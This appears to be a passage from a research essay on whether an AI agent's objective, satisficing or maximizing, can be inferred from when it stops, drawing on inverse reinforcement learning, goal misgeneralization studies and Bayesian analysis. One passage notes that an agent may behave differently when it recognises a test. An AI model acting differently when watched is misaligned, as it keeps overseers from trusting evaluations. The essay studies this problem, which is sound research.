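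A fixed penalty per hour would not explain Opus's response to the time limit. If the benefit of a slower schedule outweighs the penalty in an eight-hour run, and the schedule also fits into four hours, the benefit outweighs the same penalty in a four-hour run. A penalty that shrinks as the limit grows could explain the response, and the turn penalty that Golubev and colleagues used in software-repair training works this way. An agent trained under many such limits might learn to work longer whenever it has more time, because doing so would maximize its training reward. Nothing published shows that Anthropic trained Opus like this. Imitating people who plan their work around deadlines could also produce the habit, without any penalty.

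## Can an agent's objective be inferred from when it stops?

A developer who knows what reward an agent received in training doesn't necessarily know what objective the agent learned, and has to infer it from the agent's behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning studies a version of this problem. It tries to find the reward an agent is maximizing, given its behavior in some environment, but usually many different rewards fit the same behavior.

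### Many objectives fit one stopping point

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate harmless ambiguity from the kind that matters. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which behavior is best, so the incentives stay the same. A reward that is the same whatever the agent does is a special case, because every behavior is optimal under it and no experiment can rule it out. The ambiguity that matters arises when two rewards represent different incentives but favor the same behavior in the environment where the agent was observed.

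The ten-attempt task has this ambiguity. An agent that submits a solution scoring 0.72 on its third attempt may value all passing solutions equally, or it may value higher scores but not enough to keep trying. Agents with these two objectives could behave differently in another task.

Adding a constant to the reward leaves the best behavior unchanged only because Amin and Singh's agents collect rewards forever. If the episode ends when the agent submits, a constant reward or penalty per attempt can change when it is best to stop, so an observer who ignored the constant could badly mispredict when the agent will stop.

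### Rewards for things the agent never does

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards could still explain an agent's behaviour even with unlimited data. If an agent always acts optimally, an observer sees only the situations its best actions lead to. Rewards in other situations can be almost anything, as long as they aren't so high that the agent should have gone there.

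They don't discuss episodes that end at success, but their theorems apply to such episodes. Suppose first that the agent chooses to submit its 0.72 solution with seven attempts left. If it is choosing optimally, continuing can't be worth more to it than submitting, so it can't care only about quality. Using the remaining attempts would raise the expected quality to about 0.88.

If the environment closes the episode at 0.72, the agent has no choice about stopping, so the observer doesn't learn even that much. An objective that assigns 1,000 to each further improvement fits the behavior as well as one that assigns zero. Watching an agent that sometimes tries every available action doesn't help either. Skalse and colleagues show that such behavior reveals more about the agent's reward, but still nothing about situations that cannot occur.

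They also prove that a reward inferred in one environment may be useless in another. If rewards can depend on where an action leads, a reward can fit the agent's behavior in the first environment perfectly and still take any value where the second environment responds differently to an action. Keeping a task open after a pass changes how the environment responds to a passing solution, which is where the question of satisficing arises.

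### Separating goals from competence

These results assume that the agent is good at achieving its objective. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behavior. An agent that stops at 0.72 could have a perfect planner and a reward for any pass, or a reward for the highest quality and a poor planner that misjudges the chance of finding a better solution.

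Any reward is consistent with any observed behavior if there are no restrictions on the planner, because the planner could be one that produces that behavior whatever the reward is.

Such a planner sounds contrived, so one might hope that the simplest explanation would be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner together. Any such program already contains enough information to generate the behavior. With a few more lines, it can be turned into one of three degenerate explanations:

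- The agent has no reward, and its planner just produces the behavior.
- The agent earns a reward for each action it actually takes and never looks ahead.
- The agent is penalized for each of those actions and always picks the worst option.

These explanations are therefore about as simple as the simplest one. Reversing both the goal and the planning in a sensible explanation also adds very little length, so the explanation that an agent wants bad solutions and plans against its own goal is about as simple as the explanation that it wants good solutions and plans well.

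The first degenerate explanation closely resembles the learned routine in the ten-attempt task. Preferring simple explanations could therefore favor a routine over satisficing.

Armstrong and Mindermann, writing about human preferences, conclude that inferring a goal requires assumptions about how the agent plans, which its behavior alone can't supply. They point out that people make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree. With an AI agent, researchers can test some of the assumptions, for example by asking it to predict how much another attempt would help, or by making it continue and seeing whether its work improves.

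### Other reasons to stop early

Suppose that a task stays open, the reward rises with quality, and an agent stops at a quality of 0.72 with attempts to spare. Either satisficing or a hidden penalty for effort would explain this. A quality maximizer that loses 0.045 per attempt accepts exactly the same solutions as a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.7, because another attempt at 0.7 would gain only (1 − 0.7)²/2 = 0.045 on average. The task need not state the penalty. An agent trained with a penalty for extra turns, as in the software-repair work of Golubev and colleagues, might still act as if turns were penalized after the penalty was removed.

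Making quality more valuable would help to tell these two agents apart. If its value doubles and the penalty for effort stays the same, the maximizer's threshold rises to about 0.79, but a satisficer with a fixed standard still stops at 0.7.

The agent may also wrongly believe that there is little left to gain. Suppose each attempt reduces the reward by only 0.001, but the agent thinks that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 0.75. At 0.72, it expects another attempt to gain 0.0006, so it stops. The true expected gain is 0.039. This mistake is plausible because all the models in OWE-Bench overestimated their own scores. Researchers could ask the agent, just before it stops, how much it expects another attempt to gain. If it correctly predicts a worthwhile improvement and stops anyway, a mistaken belief isn't the reason.

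Another possibility is that the agent can't do better. The ten-attempt task assumes that each attempt is independent, but a real agent may keep returning to the same idea. If researchers make it continue and its work doesn't improve, it probably lost nothing by stopping. If its work does improve, it was able to do better, though it may not have known that.

A prompt that asks for brevity, or training that favored short answers, can have the same effect. In WUJI's debugging experiment, changing the prompt's wording made the same model look further. An agent that stops early because someone asked it to may be maximizing a reward for following instructions.

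Finally, stopping may be a habit carried over from training. Higher stakes wouldn't necessarily change a habit, and neither would an accurate forecast of what more work would achieve. Habit is therefore harder to distinguish from satisficing than the other explanations are.

### Watching the agent in several environments

Amin and Singh show that an observer who can freely change how the environment responds to actions needs only a small number of well-chosen environments to recover the reward, apart from its scale and an added constant.

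Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a similar result for an agent that chooses at random but favors actions with higher value. If there are n situations and k actions in each, the reward consists of nk numbers, but behavior supplies only n(k − 1) because the probabilities of the actions in each situation must add up to 1. With two actions, stop and continue, behavior supplies half of the numbers the observer needs. The observer can get the rest by also watching the agent in a second environment that is different enough, or in the same environment with a different discount factor.

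*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for whether the environments differ enough. It also shows that data from several agents can sometimes be used to train a successful agent for a new environment even when the reward remains ambiguous.

A second version of the ten-attempt task could make half of all attempts crash and score zero. The expected gain from another attempt would then be half as large, so the maximizer that loses 0.045 per attempt would accept anything above about 0.58. A satisficer with a fixed standard would still require at least 0.7, so an observer who saw both versions could tell the maximizer from the satisficer.

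A satisficer of the kind Simon described is harder to identify because it lowers its standard where good options are scarce, so it might end up accepting 0.58 as well. But it would lower its standard only after some disappointing attempts, while a maximizer that knew the crash rate would accept 0.6 on its first attempt.

Even with more environments, Armstrong and Mindermann's result still holds if the observer knows nothing about the planner. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that an observer may also be unable to infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, even when the agent is competent and the observer knows its objective. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its usual patients. It is then used for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure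 at a fixed level. Two different models of the disease fit everything the system has seen. For the new patients, one model gives the first treatment an average score of 0.2 and the second 0.8, while the other gives them 0.8 and 0.4. Watching the system treat its usual patients doesn't reveal which model it has learned.

Bellot and colleagues can still put limits on what the system believes. In this example, its estimate must put the second treatment between 0.4 worse and 0.8 better than the first. The limits are informative because some of the usual patients already had that level of blood pressure. If none had, the same formula would allow anything from 1 worse to 1 better, which is no information. An agent that has only seen episodes end at success is in a similar position when a task stays open after a pass.

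The agent may also behave differently because it is being watched. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that methods for inferring rewards usually assume that the agent's behavior doesn't depend on how the data are collected. That assumption fails if the agent can recognize a test. It might then work longer or stop sooner than it would in ordinary use.

Inferred rewards can still be useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, cites their success in predicting trajectories and guiding self-driving cars in unfamiliar surroundings. Those rewards were inferred from expert demonstrations, so it is reasonable to assume some competence. But when an agent stops surprisingly early, its competence is part of what we are trying to determine.

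### Training can leave a routine instead of a goal

The agent may have neither kind of objective. One account discussed in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* is that reward is not the optimization target. On this account, reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it, and the agent need not come to want it. The routine learned in the ten-attempt task could develop this way.

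Training selects for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward. It therefore won't necessarily produce agents that pursue high reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Reaching the coin ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned to move right, which in training had always earned the same reward as going for the coin.

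This is called goal misgeneralization, where an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues emphasize in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that it can happen even when the designers specified the reward correctly.

A learned proxy can also make an agent do too much. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. The agent looked insatiable, but if later rewards count for less, it was giving up reward by following a habit it had learned when keys were scarce.

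Language models are a harder case because they learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. If a model already reasons about how to earn a high score, training could strengthen that reasoning, so we can't assume that training produces only routines.

The distinction matters for safety. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* compares an agent that seeks reward with a "kludge", a collection of learned motives that happen to work well in training. The two may behave identically during training. The reward seeker would have a reason to try new strategies as it became more capable, while the kludge would be less likely to pursue unfamiliar strategies competently. An agent's habit of stopping early doesn't show that it would be content with limited resources in a new situation.

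### How much should a stop change our minds?

The explanations can be weighed with Bayes' rule, which multiplies each one's starting probability by how likely the observed behavior would be if that explanation were true, then scales the results to add up to 100%. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) uses this method to judge whether an object moving around a grid is pursuing a goal or following fixed rules. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies a related method to language models. It infers a range of possible rewards instead of a single best guess and uses the width of that range to measure how ambiguous the reward is.

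Suppose we begin with even odds that an agent is a satisficer or a quality maximizer. If every episode ends automatically at the first acceptable solution, both kinds of agent are certain to stop there, so seeing the agent stop leaves the odds even, whether we watch one episode or a thousand.

Now suppose the task stays open and the reward is graded. Say that a satisficer would stop at the first pass with probability 0.9 and a maximizer with probability 0.1. These numbers are only for illustration. If the agent stops, the probability that it is a satisficer becomes

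$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

That evidence looks strong only because the calculation leaves out other explanations. Suppose a trained habit is equally likely at the outset and would also produce the stop with probability 0.9. The probability of satisficing is then 0.9/1.9, or 47%. The stop is still strong evidence against maximizing, but it doesn't favor satisficing over habit.

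Researchers could separate those two with a faulty check, like the one that wrongly passed a solution of 0.41 in the ten-attempt task. The table uses assumed probabilities of continuing after the false pass: 0.9 for a satisficer or a quality maximizer that can see the true quality, and 0.1 for an agent with the habit.

| What the observer has seen | Satisficer | Quality maximizer | Trained habit |
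|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| It stops at the first pass when success ends the episode | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| It also stops at the first pass in an open graded task | 47% | 5% | 47% |
| It also continues after a false pass | 82% | 9% | 9% |

Seeing the agent stop at a genuine pass 100 more times would not help distinguish satisficing from habit, since both would make it stop there. One test in which they would lead to different behavior is more informative than any number of these repeats.

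Repeated stops may not even be strong evidence against the maximizer. If a maximizer stops 10% of the time by chance, a second stop reduces the probability that the agent is a maximizer from 5% to under 1%. But if the 10% figure arises because one maximizer in ten has a hidden cost of effort, those agents will stop every time, and a second stop adds almost no evidence. If such costs are common, the first stop is weaker evidence too. Suppose half of all maximizers have a cost that makes them stop with probability 0.9. Maximizers overall then stop with probability 0.5, and the original two-way comparison gives a 64% probability that the agent is satisficing, instead of 90%.

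The answer also depends on which explanations are being compared. Langosco and colleagues applied the method of Orseau and colleagues to agents in a maze. It gave a 99.99% probability that an agent heading reliably for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, but only 7% for an agent that had memorized a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The method could not have identified a satisficer, because the only goals it included were particular squares and it had no model of how a satisficer would behave.

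### A training comparison that could help

A more direct test would be to change the ending rule in training and see whether the agent's stopping point changes. Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, with a pass mark of 0.7 and a reward equal to the quality of the best solution. One copy's episodes would end at the first passing solution, while the other's would stay open for all ten attempts unless the agent chose to submit sooner.

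Both copies would then take the same test, in which tasks stay open after a pass and the pass mark is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The instructions would state that only the quality of the best solution counts, that extra attempts carry no penalty, and how much another attempt is likely to help. After each attempt, the agent would be told whether it had passed, but a few of these checks would be faulty.

The table shows how many attempts different kinds of agent would make on average.

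| Kind of agent | Pass mark 0.5 | Pass mark 0.7 | Pass mark 0.9 | After a false pass at 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality maximizer | 10 | 10 | 10 | Continues |
| Satisficer with its own standard of 0.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | Continues |
| Quality maximizer with a hidden cost of 0.045 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | Continues |
| Satisficer that adopts the pass mark | 2.0 | 3.2 | 6.5 | Continues |
| Habit of stopping at a pass | 2.0 | 3.2 | 6.5 | Stops |

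The second and third agents behave identically here, so the test would also need versions in which quality is worth more or attempts often crash. An agent whose only objective is the official result could also stop after a false pass, which would make it look like the agent with the habit.

If the two copies behave alike, the ending rule probably doesn't determine when they stop. If the copy trained on open tasks uses all ten attempts and the other stops at the first pass, the ending rule caused the difference. That would undermine the claim that training produces satisficers in general, because changing the environment would have been enough to prevent the early stop.

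This result would not show that the other copy learned to stop from training on episodes that ended at success. The environment always ended those episodes, so that copy never practiced stopping. The original model may already have had the habit, perhaps from imitating recorded runs, and only training on the open tasks may have changed it. Researchers would therefore need to test the original model as well, and to train several copies of each kind, because training runs can turn out differently by chance.

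The proportion of open tasks could also matter. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. But missing the coin in those levels meant losing the entire reward, whereas stopping at the first pass in the ten-attempt task lowers the expected reward by only 0.065. If 2% of tasks were open, the average loss would be 0.0013, which might have little effect on training.

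*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) suggests a possible remedy. Its method favors training environments in which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward, and it was more robust than choosing environments at random. Here, that would mean training the agent more often on open tasks in which stopping early loses a lot of reward.

Published experiments contain parts of this comparison. Langosco and colleagues varied the training levels and observed which goal the agent learned, but reaching the coin always ended the episode. Pronovost and colleagues changed how the learning algorithm valued endings, but did not test whether agents would improve a solution that was already acceptable. OWE-Bench and Gauntlet gave agents room to improve, but tested finished models whose training the researchers did not control. None of these four both varied the ending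 rule in a controlled way and tested whether the agent passes up a better solution.
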